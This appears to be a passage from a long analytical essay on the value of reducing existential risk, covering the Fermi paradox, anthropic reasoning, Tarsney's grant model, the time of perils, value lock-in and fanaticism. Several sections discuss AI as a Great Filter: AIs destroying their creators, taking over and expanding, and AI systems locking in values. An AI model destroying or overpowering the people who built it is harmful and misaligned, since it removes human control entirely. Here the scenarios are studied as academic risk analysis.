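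Fast expansion would explain why we don't see alien civilisations, because a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the light from its first settlements. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a formula for the size of this effect. It covers the expanding civilisations that would have reached us by now if they had travelled at the speed of light. If they move at a fraction v of that speed, a share v³ would already be here and the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible but still on their way. The visible share is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light but only 3 per cent at 99 per cent of it.

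In Hanson's model, expansion happens repeatedly, which is mildly encouraging for a civilisation that hopes to do the same. But if expanding ("loud") civilisations begin as quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever becomes loud.

Humanity may not be early, in which case there is no puzzle to explain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* proposes that the steps leading to intelligent life had to wait until Earth's environment allowed them, and were not improbable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that the absence of visible civilisations is weaker evidence against expansion if most expansion is hard to detect.

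### Reasoning from our own existence

Olson and Ord reach a gloomier view of q by treating our existence as evidence. They use the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. A possible world with twice as many observers in your position is then twice as likely to be the real one.

Let γ be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear in empty space. The number that find themselves, at the present date, in a region nobody has settled is proportional to:

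γ × e^(−γqv³s)

The second factor is the fraction of space still empty, and *s* is a constant that reflects how much time and space earlier civilisations have had. Olson and Ord treat every power of ten for γ as equally likely, so the starting probability density is proportional to 1/γ. The self-indication assumption multiplies this by the number of civilisations in our position, so the two γs cancel. Adding up the result over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). The starting probabilities for q must therefore be divided by q, and those for v by v³. If fewer civilisations expand, more like ours can arise before space fills up.

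Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that 1 per cent or 50 per cent of civilisations expand. Dividing by q gives the lower figure 50 times the weight of the higher one, which raises its probability to 98 per cent and cuts the average chance of expansion from 25.5 per cent to about 2 per cent. In Tarsney's model, a thirteenfold cut in the chance of settlement would roughly halve the threshold for r, to 0.00007. The effect on estimates of speed is stronger. Someone who starts out thinking a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9 per cent confident of the slower speed.

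A search that finds nobody partly reverses the result for speed. If the search would have detected a tenth of the visible civilisations, confidence in the slower speed drops to 88 per cent, and a perfect search would return it to 50 per cent. But no such search restores the estimate of q, because an empty sky limits only γ × q, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and a low q is always compatible with a high γ. Olson and Ord also show that the division applies separately to every independent hurdle that all civilisations face, including surviving long enough to build starships. Their estimate of q would return to its starting value only once humanity had begun to expand.

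The prediction about probe speed is meant as a test of the reasoning behind it. If very fast probes turn out to be practical, that reasoning is flawed and no longer supports pessimism about survival.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. A world gets no extra weight for having more observers, but it does for having a larger share of them in your position, so the answer depends on whom you count as an observer.

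If you count only civilisations at our stage, the 50 per cent probability of the lower value of q barely changes. Where such civilisations are too rare to fill much of space, nearly all of them see an empty sky whatever q is, and most of the possibilities are like this if γ can be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, as Olson and Ord suggest it might be. If you also count everyone who will ever live in settled galaxies, the estimate of q falls again. Expansion could produce such large populations that it would be surprising to live before it, unless it hardly ever happens. In a large universe, this again means dividing the probability of each value of q by roughly q.

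In the example of the crowded galaxy, the self-indication assumption makes the galaxy with 1,000 civilisations 1,000 times more likely, which raises the probability that none expand from 53 to 99 per cent. Katja Grace made an argument of this kind in 2010. The self-sampling assumption, if it counts only civilisations at our stage, leaves the probability at 53 per cent. Critics object that the self-indication assumption can make people almost certain that the universe is crowded before they have looked at the sky. But the self-sampling assumption has no agreed rule for whom to count, so neither assumption gives a firm basis for estimating our chances.

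### AI as the cause of the silence

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI might destroy most civilisations before they settle other planets. If civilisations typically lasted less than 200 years, few would exist at any one time, and it would not be surprising that radio searches have found none.

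If AI destroys the civilisations that build it, that would explain why we don't hear from them, but not why we don't see their machines. An AI capable of destroying a civilisation might well be capable of expanding too, and its waste heat would look the same as any civilisation's. Suppose 1,000 civilisations had arisen in our galaxy, their own AIs had destroyed them all, and each AI then had a 1 per cent chance of expanding visibly. We should expect ten expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000.

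Olson and Ord's q covers expansion by anything that a civilisation creates, so an AI that kills its makers and settles the galaxy counts as a success. If their argument is right, that kind of takeover is less likely than we would otherwise think, and so is expansion by humans. Disasters that leave nothing able to expand, such as a war that destroys people and machines together, would then be more likely.

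Defenders of the AI explanation can reply that a lethal AI need not survive for long. It might design a weapon that wrecks the industry it depends on, or stop working when nobody is left to run the power stations. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes a gentler version in which civilisations die out because they have too few children. Their machines never become conscious, remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. Dougan suggests that if machines did become conscious, we would see them colonising the universe. But consciousness doesn't seem necessary for expansion, since plants spread without it. We would also see nothing if no other civilisation had ever built such machines.

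Another possible reply is that hostile AIs expand too fast for us to see them coming. This could explain why we see none in distant galaxies, but not in the Milky Way, where a fast expansion that began at almost any time in the past few billion years would have reached Earth long ago. The reply works there only if no such AI has ever arisen in our galaxy, and the main explanation would then be that such AIs are rare.

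Unlike explanations based on choice, a danger that comes from AI itself could threaten every civilisation that develops the technology, however different their cultures. But it would have to destroy almost every one. If AI destroyed 99 per cent of 1,000 civilisations and left no machines able to spread, ten would survive, and all ten would have had to stay at home or remain hidden for us to see none.

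## How long the result would last

A civilisation that survives the arrival of AI could still be destroyed later. Tarsney's models include these later dangers in r, the yearly rate of nullifying events. This rate matters more than any other parameter, for two reasons. If civilisation settles other stars, EV(L), the expected value of the $1 million grant for reducing existential risk, varies roughly with 1/r⁴. The value of r is also uncertain by many powers of ten, and Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 10⁻²⁰ a year.

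| Parameter in the cubic growth model | Change | EV(L) grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of settlement | from a tenth of light speed to light speed | at most 1,000 |
| p | from Tarsney's estimate to Todd's | 5 million |
| Value of a settled star | from Space Opera to Dyson Spheres | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| r | from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |

In the steady state model, the same fall in r raises EV(L) only about a millionfold.

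### Catastrophe and replacement

Tarsney's r combines the rate of later catastrophes with the rate of replacement. Replacement means that, after humanity has died out, another intelligent species evolves on Earth or a civilisation arrives from elsewhere and takes its place.

He puts later catastrophes at no more than 0.01 a year, because he thinks the present rate is no higher and sees no reason to expect it to be higher in the far future. He gives only a combined limit for new species and arrivals, of no more than 10⁻⁶ a year. The evidence on new species and arrivals is poor. Biologists know little about how ordinary mammalian intelligence became human intelligence, and our own case is a biased sample, since only an intelligent species could ask the question. Estimates of how often civilisations arise elsewhere differ by more than 200 powers of ten. If Hanson and his colleagues are right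 that we could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years, arrivals would add between 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

These limits mean that replacement alone can't defeat the case for the grant in the cubic growth model. Even at a replacement rate of 10⁻⁶ a year, L would be worth 47 million valons if there were no catastrophes, so a critic has to argue that civilisation is fragile. In the steady state model, L would be worth 0.012 valons at that rate, so a critic need only argue that Earth would produce another intelligent species within about 80 million years, somewhat longer than the time since the dinosaurs died out.

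Replacement cancels the grant only for someone who doesn't mind who the inhabitants are. Anyone who cares about humanity in particular, or doubts that the newcomers would live well, should leave some replacements out of r. (An AI takeover raises the same question.)

### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk think it is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The name for this idea, the "time of perils", comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds inventing the means to destroy themselves before learning to control them.

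Estimates of present risk are often high. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then. One in six per century is about 0.0018 a year, more than 13 times Tarsney's threshold of 0.000135. If the risk stayed at that level for ever, L would be worth about 0.00004 valons even with interstellar settlement.

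High estimates of risk can therefore weaken the case for reducing it. Thorstad argues this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and a later version, *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of civilisation has the same value and the same risk of extinction, R. A civilisation that survives this century can expect to last 1/R centuries, counting this one. That is five centuries if R is 20 per cent and 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries.

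- At 20 per cent, the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points. Two per cent of five centuries is a tenth of a century.
- At 0.1 per cent, the chance rises by 0.01 percentage points. That share of 1,000 centuries is also a tenth of a century.

When risk is higher, the programme can prevent more of it, but there is less future to protect, and here the two effects cancel exactly. They no longer cancel if later centuries are worth more than this one. The next table gives the programme's value as a multiple of the present century's value. The last row extends Thorstad's method to cubic growth.

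| How the value of a century grows | Lasting risk of 20 per cent per century | Lasting risk of 0.1 per cent per century |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 100 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 200,000 |
| With the cube of time | 60 | 600 million |

Pessimism about the risk lowers the programme's value even more if the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points, which is how Tarsney defines p. With no growth in value, cutting the risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a cut from 2 to 1 per cent.

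A pessimist can avoid the problem if risk will fall. Suppose it stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.1 per cent. The programme is worth 16 centuries, even without growth. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give that figure only for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.) The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts 20 centuries, civilisation has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving it, and the programme is worth only 0.4 centuries.

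But the pessimist doesn't have to be sure that risk will fall. If there is a one in ten chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20 per cent for ever, the programme is still worth about 16 centuries. To defeat the case, Thorstad has to show that a large and lasting fall is very unlikely, and criticising the arguments for such a fall doesn't quite show that.

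His criticisms are still good. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Political unity would give governments a reason to protect everyone, but it would give a country with a twentieth of the world's people only twenty times as many people to protect.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with an economic model in which risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β. C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of goods and services that improve safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a society that allocated its resources well would move more and more workers into safety. Under some conditions, risk then falls fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions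 of years. Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for a time of perils, but his main objection is that the dangers pessimists fear most come from new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. And countries tend to underspend on safety when everyone shares the benefit.

A dangerous period that ended before the year 3022 would affect p in Tarsney's model but not r. If risk stayed at 20 per cent per century until then, a civilisation that the grant saved this century would have a 13 per cent chance of surviving the next nine centuries. An estimate of p that ignored those centuries would be about 7.5 times too high. Correcting it would lower the cubic threshold from 0.000135 to about 0.00008.

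### Whether settlement makes civilisation safer

Another common reason for expecting risk to fall is that settlements on other planets would act as backups against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but removing all natural risk would lower Ord's total for the next century only from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. He puts natural risk over that period at one in 10,000 and attributes most of the remaining risk to dangers that people create, especially engineered pathogens and AI systems with the wrong goals.

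Suppose civilisation faces a risk of 0.001 a year on one planet, and a tenth of that risk comes from dangers that could reach every settlement. Then r can't fall below 0.0001, however many stars civilisation settles. L would be worth up to 3.3 valons and could be worth more than the health grant. If the shared dangers made up a fifth of the risk, r couldn't fall below 0.0002, and L would be worth at most 0.2 valons.

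Distance gives some protection against a hostile AI, because a warning sent at the speed of light travels faster than the AI's probes. A colony 10 light years from the outbreak could have 90 years' notice if the probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light, ten years if they moved at half, and about five weeks if they moved at 99 per cent. Distance gives less protection against dangerous information, because the plans for a pathogen, or a hostile program, can travel by radio and arrive as early as any warning. A colony could refuse to run software or build anything from outside, but it would have to give up much of the benefit of contact with other systems.

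Thorstad also objects that this protection would come too late. He finds it implausible that a few colonists on Mars would seriously hinder a machine able to take control of Earth, and settlements many light years apart are probably millennia away. This is a strong objection to the claim that settlement will end a short time of perils. It is a weaker objection to assuming a low r in Tarsney's model, where most of the value at the threshold arrives more than 10,000 years after 3022.

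Settlement could even raise r. At the threshold, the most valuable years come when civilisation has about a million stars. If a disaster at any one of them could spread to all the others, each star would have to produce such a disaster less than once in 7.4 billion years to keep r below 0.000135. Thorstad mentions that some writers, including Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, expect settlement to increase existential risk, for example through military conflict. Sandberg argues that nobody could profit from attacking an occupied system, which is some reassurance about wars of conquest but less about an attacker who only wants to eliminate a rival.

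A civilisation on one planet has fewer places to watch, and its government could hear about a dangerous project in a fraction of a second instead of decades later. But a disaster it failed to stop could reach everyone. Natural dangers also matter much more, because the steady state threshold is only 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, and Ord's estimate of natural risk is about 10⁻⁶ a year, over 80 times as high. With a population like today's, asteroids and supervolcanoes alone would keep L below the health grant unless people found ways to survive them. If Earth supported 12 trillion digital minds, nullifying events would only have to be rarer than one in 42,000 years for L to exceed the health grant, and natural dangers would hardly matter.

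A civilisation that spread through the solar system but no further would be more durable than one confined to Earth and less durable than one spread across several star systems. Its scattered habitats would survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but radio signals could travel between any two of them within hours, and weapons could probably do so within a few years.

### Lock-in

Thorstad deliberately leaves out one argument for a time of perils, that AI itself might end it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine a version of this idea in *AGI and Lock-in*. Governments and movements change partly because their founders die, their successors want different things, and officials lose interest or change sides. AI systems need not age, and they could store a set of values exactly and enforce it without tiring.

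Exact storage relies on error correction, which keeps several copies and uses the majority to repair any that change. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year, and a system compares five copies every year and replaces the bad ones. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same year, a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Over the 10¹⁴ years until the last stars burn out, the chance of losing the original would be about one in 1,000. With seven copies, it would be about one in 300 million.

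Enforcement would require copies of a trusted AI system to watch laboratories, factories and launch sites, and to check one another's behaviour. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century in history, but he still thinks a society could remain stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital. He also suggests that as technology nears its limits, rulers would have more control over the world and less to gain from further change, so some government might decide to keep things as they were.

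If lock-in cut r from 0.001 to 0.00001, EV(L) would rise almost 100 millionfold with interstellar settlement and a hundredfold without it. But lock-in could lower only the part of r that comes from catastrophes. It would not affect how soon another species would have replaced us if we had died out, so even a perfectly stable civilisation might have an r of up to 0.000001.

The error-correction figures assume that copies fail independently. Finnveden points out that digital error correction can't protect data on a hard drive whose magnetism fades, because every copy on the drive fades too. Regular copying onto new hardware would solve that problem. A flaw in the original values is worse, because error correction preserves it. An attack that fools one copy of an AI official may also fool all the others.

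It may also be impossible to freeze an AI system's values without freezing the rest of its mind. Present systems store goals and knowledge together in the same network of numbers, so further learning might change a system's goals, but without it the system might fail to recognise a new threat. Signal delays would make the problem worse, so a single planet or solar system looks much easier to lock in than a galaxy.

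Some rulers might not want to spend resources on making the arrangement permanent. Finnveden gives the examples of rulers who discount the future and rulers who care little about the most likely kinds of drift. Someone would also first have to gain enough power to impose the arrangement, perhaps through the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

Lock-in would preserve a tyranny just as effectively as a good society, and a permanent tyranny would still pass Tarsney's test. If a locked-in future has a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to be good. If the chance of a good future were below half, a grant that only kept civilisation going would do harm on average.

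Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody has done so. Lock-in would remove much of that difference for any reform made just before it.

### Survival as evidence

Long survival is itself evidence that r is low, and a simple example shows how quickly that evidence builds up. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, discusses two figures for the risk of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thinks this is at least ten times too high. Suppose r is either 0.001 or 0.0001, and the two are equally likely at the start. After t years without a nullifying event, the probability that the higher rate is the true one is:

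e^(−0.001t) / (e^(−0.001t) + e^(−0.0001t))

The effective rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities at the time.

| Years without a nullifying event | Probability of the higher rate | Effective rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 0.00055 |
| 1,000 | 29 per cent | 0.00036 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 per cent | 0.00011 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.0001 |

A civilisation with the higher rate would rarely last 5,000 years, so one that has lasted that long probably has the lower rate. In the cubic growth model, L would be worth 0.004 valons at a constant rate of 0.00055. The correct method, however, is to calculate EV(L) at each rate and average the results, 0.000344 and 3.32, which gives about 1.7 valons. This makes L worth more than the health grant, and almost all of its value comes from the possibility that Ng is right. In the steady state model, the same two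 rates give only 0.00007 valons.

The lowest rate that anyone takes seriously therefore tends to dominate the calculation. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If the rate of catastrophe stayed at 0.0001 a year, the chance of surviving even one million years would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So anyone who gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years must think there is about a 1 per cent chance that the rate is, or will become, far lower than that. Even if replacements then kept r at 10⁻⁶, that 1 per cent would add 474,000 valons to EV(L) in the cubic growth model.

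Nobody has yet observed the quiet millennia in the table, and humanity's record so far is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody would be here to notice if humanity had not survived, and because the most dangerous technologies are recent. If annual rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 had been equally likely in 1945, 81 years of survival would have lowered the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 31 per cent, even without correcting for the fact that only survivors can make the calculation. The method also assumes a constant rate, whereas new inventions can bring new dangers. Tarsney observes that a century ago hardly anyone could have imagined most of the existential risks that worry people today.

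## How the choice of model changes the value of reducing risk

Tarsney's two models differ in more than whether anyone leaves the solar system, because he values other stars differently from the Sun's system. In his main figures, a settled star is worth a twentieth as much as Earth. When he tries the Dyson Spheres value for other stars, he leaves the Sun's system at its present level. We can isolate the effect of settlement by assuming that every star, including the Sun, produces the same value each year, as in the earlier example of Dyson swarms. Tarsney does not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from his star density and his settlement speed of a tenth of the speed of light.

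### What settlement adds

Call the yearly value of a star v. The first nullifying event is 1/r years away on average, so the home system produces v/r before it happens. While settlers are still inside the Milky Way, the other stars together produce 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ × v/r⁴. Dividing the second amount by the first gives:

value from other stars / value from home ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ / r³

The value of a star and the effect of the grant cancel out, so the ratio is the average number of stars that civilisation will have settled when the first nullifying event happens.

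| r (events per year) | Average time between events | Value from other stars, as a multiple of value from home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.55 |
| 0.0082 | 122 years | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 550 |
| 0.000135 | 7,400 years | 225,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 550 million |

The cube rule fails below the last row of the table because settlers begin to run out of unsettled parts of the galaxy. At r = 10⁻⁶, the multiple is about 79 billion, whereas the formula gives 550 billion.

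The top rows are the least reliable. Stars near the Sun are packed about 140 times as densely as Tarsney's average, and using that density would raise the multiple at r = 0.01 from 0.55 to 75. But if each colony took 400 years to send out new ships, the frontier would move at a fiftieth of the speed of light and the multiple would fall to 0.6. A late start also lowers the multiple most when r is high. If the first ships left 500 years late, the multiple would fall by more than 99 per cent at r = 0.01 and by 5 per cent at r = 0.0001.

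Settlement can greatly multiply the value of L, the $1 million grant for reducing existential risk, without making it better than N, the health grant. If every star were worth as much as Earth is today, settlement would multiply the value of L about 550 times at r = 0.001, but L would still be worth less than a hundredth of a valon. If every star had a Dyson swarm full of happy digital minds, L would be better than N even without settlement. Settlement changes which grant is better only between these extremes, when our home system is worth too little to justify L and r is low enough for many stars to make up the difference.

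### Mixing the models

Nobody knows which model is right, so someone who maximises expected value has to average them. If q is the probability that civilisation settles other stars, L is worth:

q × (its value with settlement) + (1 − q) × (its value without)

The first term can be much larger than the second even when q is small. The next table uses Tarsney's original values for Earth and the stars. It gives the probability of settlement at which the cubic growth model accounts for half of L's expected value, and the higher probability above which L has a greater expected value than the health grant.

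| r (events per year) | Settlement supplies half the value of L | L beats N |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.4 per cent | never |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 28,000 | 30 per cent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 28 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 48 million |

Someone who thinks that settlement has a 1 per cent chance and that r is 10⁻⁴ should therefore attribute 99.6 per cent of L's value to the cubic growth model, which describes a future they consider very unlikely. They should still choose the health grant, because L would be worth only 0.033 valons in total.

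Tarsney is also unsure about the speed of settlement, the value of a star and r. He asks how little probability a reasonable person could give to a few favourable possibilities. He does this rather than guess a full probability distribution for each quantity, because the answer would then depend on the extreme ends of the distributions, where guesses are worst. He gives settlement a probability of at least one in 1,000. If settlement happens, he gives one in 1,000 to an r of 10⁻⁶ or less, one in 100 to a speed of at least 0.8 of the speed of light, and one in a million to stars as valuable as in the Dyson Spheres scenario. He gives the remaining probability to unfavourable values, including an r of 0.001.

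| Favourable possibilities included | Combined probability | Minimum value of L in valons |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 10⁻³ | 0.0000123 |
| Settlement, high speed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000138 |
| Settlement, low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47.4 |
| Settlement, Dyson Spheres value | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| Settlement, high speed, Dyson Spheres value | 10⁻¹¹ | 6,760 |
| Settlement, low r, Dyson Spheres value | 10⁻¹² | 158 billion |
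| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 160 billion |

Even high-speed settlement is not enough on its own to make L worth more than the health grant. But a one-in-a-million chance of settlement with a low r makes L worth 47 times as much as the grant. Nearly all of L's value then comes from that chance, and only about a hundred-thousandth of a valon comes from anything else. Tarsney concludes that the case for L is robust for anyone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on such small probabilities, but he thinks it may depend significantly on interstellar settlement.

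That dependence is weaker than it looks, because his table omits the possibility of the Solar System reaching the Dyson Spheres value. Even without starships, a one-in-a-million chance of a full swarm of digital minds around the Sun is enough to make L better than the health grant.

One of the paper's reviewers suggested that a reasonable person could assign a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to high speeds and to the Dyson Spheres scenario. Tarsney considers that overconfident, since both need only technologies that look feasible and motives that make sense, but he admits that his own minimum probabilities are partly subjective. He also points out that L is worth more if favourable possibilities tend to occur together. They could instead be less likely to occur together, because a world in which $1 million makes the difference between survival and extinction is probably precarious, which makes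 a very low r less likely than usual.

The most serious problem with the method is that it leaves out very bad futures. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of an earlier version of the paper, point to a footnote which assumes that if stars turn out to be worth less than the Dyson Spheres value, they are still worth at least zero on average. But a star could also power 10²⁵ miserable minds. Such a star would cancel the value of several thousand trillion Space Opera stars, so even a tiny probability of it would make the average negative. (They write that the bad case need be only 10⁻¹⁴ times as likely as the Space Opera case, but their own figures give 10⁻¹⁶.) Whether the answer is positive or negative then depends on whether vast happiness or vast suffering is more likely, and both probabilities are tiny. Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the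 bad, and do not believe the correction overturns the paper's result. They add that the possibility of terrible futures may strengthen the case for working on the long term, if that work makes those futures less likely.

### Fanaticism

Someone who accepts all the numbers may still object to combining them this way. Choosing L because of the 47.4-valon case means relying on a scenario that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and in which the grant has a one-in-50-trillion chance of mattering. The combined probability is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Philosophers call relying on such small chances fanaticism.

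Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on such chances. List the possible results of each option from worst to best, and cut off the worst and the best results up to some probability μ at each end. Then increase μ until a different option comes out ahead. If that first happens at μ\*, the score is:

1 − 2μ\*

A score close to 1 means that trimming a very small share of the results is enough to change the answer. In the earlier choice between a clinic and a safety measure, ignoring the best 0.09 per cent of results leaves the safety measure with about a 0.01 per cent chance of saving a million QALYs, which is worth 100 QALYs, the same as the clinic. So μ\* is about 0.0009 and the score is 0.998. For L, Tarsney thinks μ\* could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though a reader with more optimistic estimates might put it at 10⁻⁸ or more. The score is only a rough guide, because it is also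 high for any choice between two nearly equal options, even if all the probabilities are ordinary.

The simplest reply is that Tarsney's p, the amount by which the grant changes the chance of survival, is deliberately far too low. Friedman and colleagues quote the writer Scott Alexander, who doubts that longtermists would ask for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001 per cent less likely, because they could probably do much better than that. Even that rate is nearly two million times as good as Tarsney's. A grant of $1 million would reduce the risk by one in 30 million, and in the steady state model, with Earth as it is today, L would then beat N whenever r was below 0.02 a year. That covers every rate Tarsney considers plausible, so the choice between his two models would no longer decide anything. The lives of people now alive would almost suffice by themselves. Seven billion people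 with 40 years left each have 280 billion QALYs to lose, and a one-in-30-million share of that is about 9,300, against 10,000 from the health grant. (Friedman and colleagues make a similar calculation but print 28 billion.)

One in 30 million is a small chance, but small chances of this sort add up. At the same rate, a $30 billion programme would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and few people would call that a fanatical gamble. Pooling grants doesn't raise the other kind of small probability. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that stars will ever support vast numbers of digital minds, every grant in the programme depends on that same chance for the value those minds would add. It therefore seems reasonable to accept a low p but be wary of conclusions that depend on the bottom rows of the table.

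Another reply is that fanaticism is harder to avoid than it sounds. There is no agreed rule for ignoring small probabilities. In earlier work Tarsney proposed a modest one, based on stochastic dominance. An option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. People must choose dominant options but may otherwise ignore small probabilities. Suppose the total value of the world depends mostly on things nobody can affect, and could lie anywhere in a huge range. A sure gain of one valon then hardly raises the chance of reaching any given level. A small chance of an enormous gain can raise it more, at every level, and so become dominant. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably great enough for his rule to require L whenever L has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

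Friedman and colleagues object that if tiny probabilities count in full, the argument applies to more than starships. A stranger who claims magical powers could promise any number of happy lives in exchange for your wallet, and someone who maximises expected value without limit would have to take the offer seriously. Anyone who uses Tarsney's table but keeps the wallet is counting some remote possibilities and dismissing others. The natural distinction is between possibilities that known physics supports, such as Dyson swarms, and those that nothing supports. But that distinction is a judgement about evidence and does not follow from expected value theory.

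### Curves with a ceiling

Cubic growth for ever and no growth at all are only two of many possible futures. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full version of the Rethink Priorities study, builds a model that accepts any path for value and any path for risk. If rⱼ is the risk in period j and vₜ the value of period t, the expected value of the world is the sum over all periods of:

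(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₜ) × vₜ

The 20 scenarios combine five curves for value (constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and logistic) with several patterns of risk. Risk may stay the same, decline steadily, fall after a time of perils, or peak several times at "great filters", the study's term for these peaks. With five great filters and an even chance of getting through each, civilisation would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting through them all.

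The logistic curve is the most useful addition because it ends in a plateau. Suppose value at first doubles every century and levels off at 1,000 times its present amount. For the earlier example of a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk, the study's formula gives these values, as multiples of the present century's value.

| Value curve | Lasting risk of 20 per cent per century | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
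|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 1,000 | 14 | 91 | 99 |
| Cubic | 60 | 590,000 | 600 million |

At high risk the two growing curves give similar answers, since civilisation seldom lasts long enough for them to separate, but at low risk they differ widely. The logistic result can never exceed 100, a tenth of the ceiling, however safe the future becomes. Once civilisation is near its plateau, lowering the risk further hardly changes what the programme is worth, just as when value never grows. With cubic growth, lower risk makes the programme worth much more, because the centuries it adds are also much more valuable than earlier ones. The value of risk reduction therefore depends mainly on the plateau's height if growth levels off, and on how safe the future is if civilisation settles other star systems.

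Rethink Priorities reports that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if time has no end, and concludes that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot overshadow the rest. This doesn't follow, because a finite value can still be large enough to dominate the calculation, as 600 million centuries would against a tenth of a century. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, a credence of one in 6 billion in cubic growth would make that scenario supply half the total expected value.

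The study's emphasis on persistence, meaning how long a programme keeps risk down, holds up better. Muñoz Morán considers periods from one year to 2,000. Longer persistence adds more value, with diminishing returns. Suppose risk is 20 per cent a century, every century has the same value and a programme halves the risk. If the effect lasts one century, it adds half a century of expected value. If it lasts ten centuries, it adds 3.3 centuries. Another ten centuries of lower risk add 1.1 more, and making the reduction permanent adds only a further 0.6. Rethink Priorities finds that great value requires fairly long-lasting effects, which may be implausible, and that vast value appears only in some of the scenarios.

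### Three corrections

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* attacks large estimates more directly. The first mistake concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in a long period. Bostrom imagined a billion years of life on Earth with room for 10¹⁶ people, and calculated that reducing risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of only about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists give for this century. People now alive can reduce the risk in nearby centuries, but can do very little about the risk in the ten millionth. A defender of Bostrom can answer that they may not need to, if the present is a "time of perils" after which the risk will fall anyway.

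*Background risk* is the risk that a programme leaves in place. Thorstad's example is a biosecurity paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk from biological catastrophes and so protects a million-year future for a population of 10 billion. One of their models gives a cost of between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20 per cent per century, a population saved from a plague will usually die out from something else within a few centuries, and the cost rises about 400-fold, to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises another fivefold. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, including background risk barely changes the cost, but limiting the reduction to this century multiplies it by 100. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100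 per year of life for the best health charities.

Tarsney's model avoids both mistakes. His p covers only the years before 3022, and r stands for everything that could go wrong afterwards. Friedman and colleagues object that the model therefore assumes effects last a thousand years before it includes any chance of their ending. Their objection is fair, because p is hard to estimate, but the omission changes the result little if the danger is moderate. Applying the threshold rate of 0.000135 to the first thousand years as well would lower the value of L by 13 per cent.

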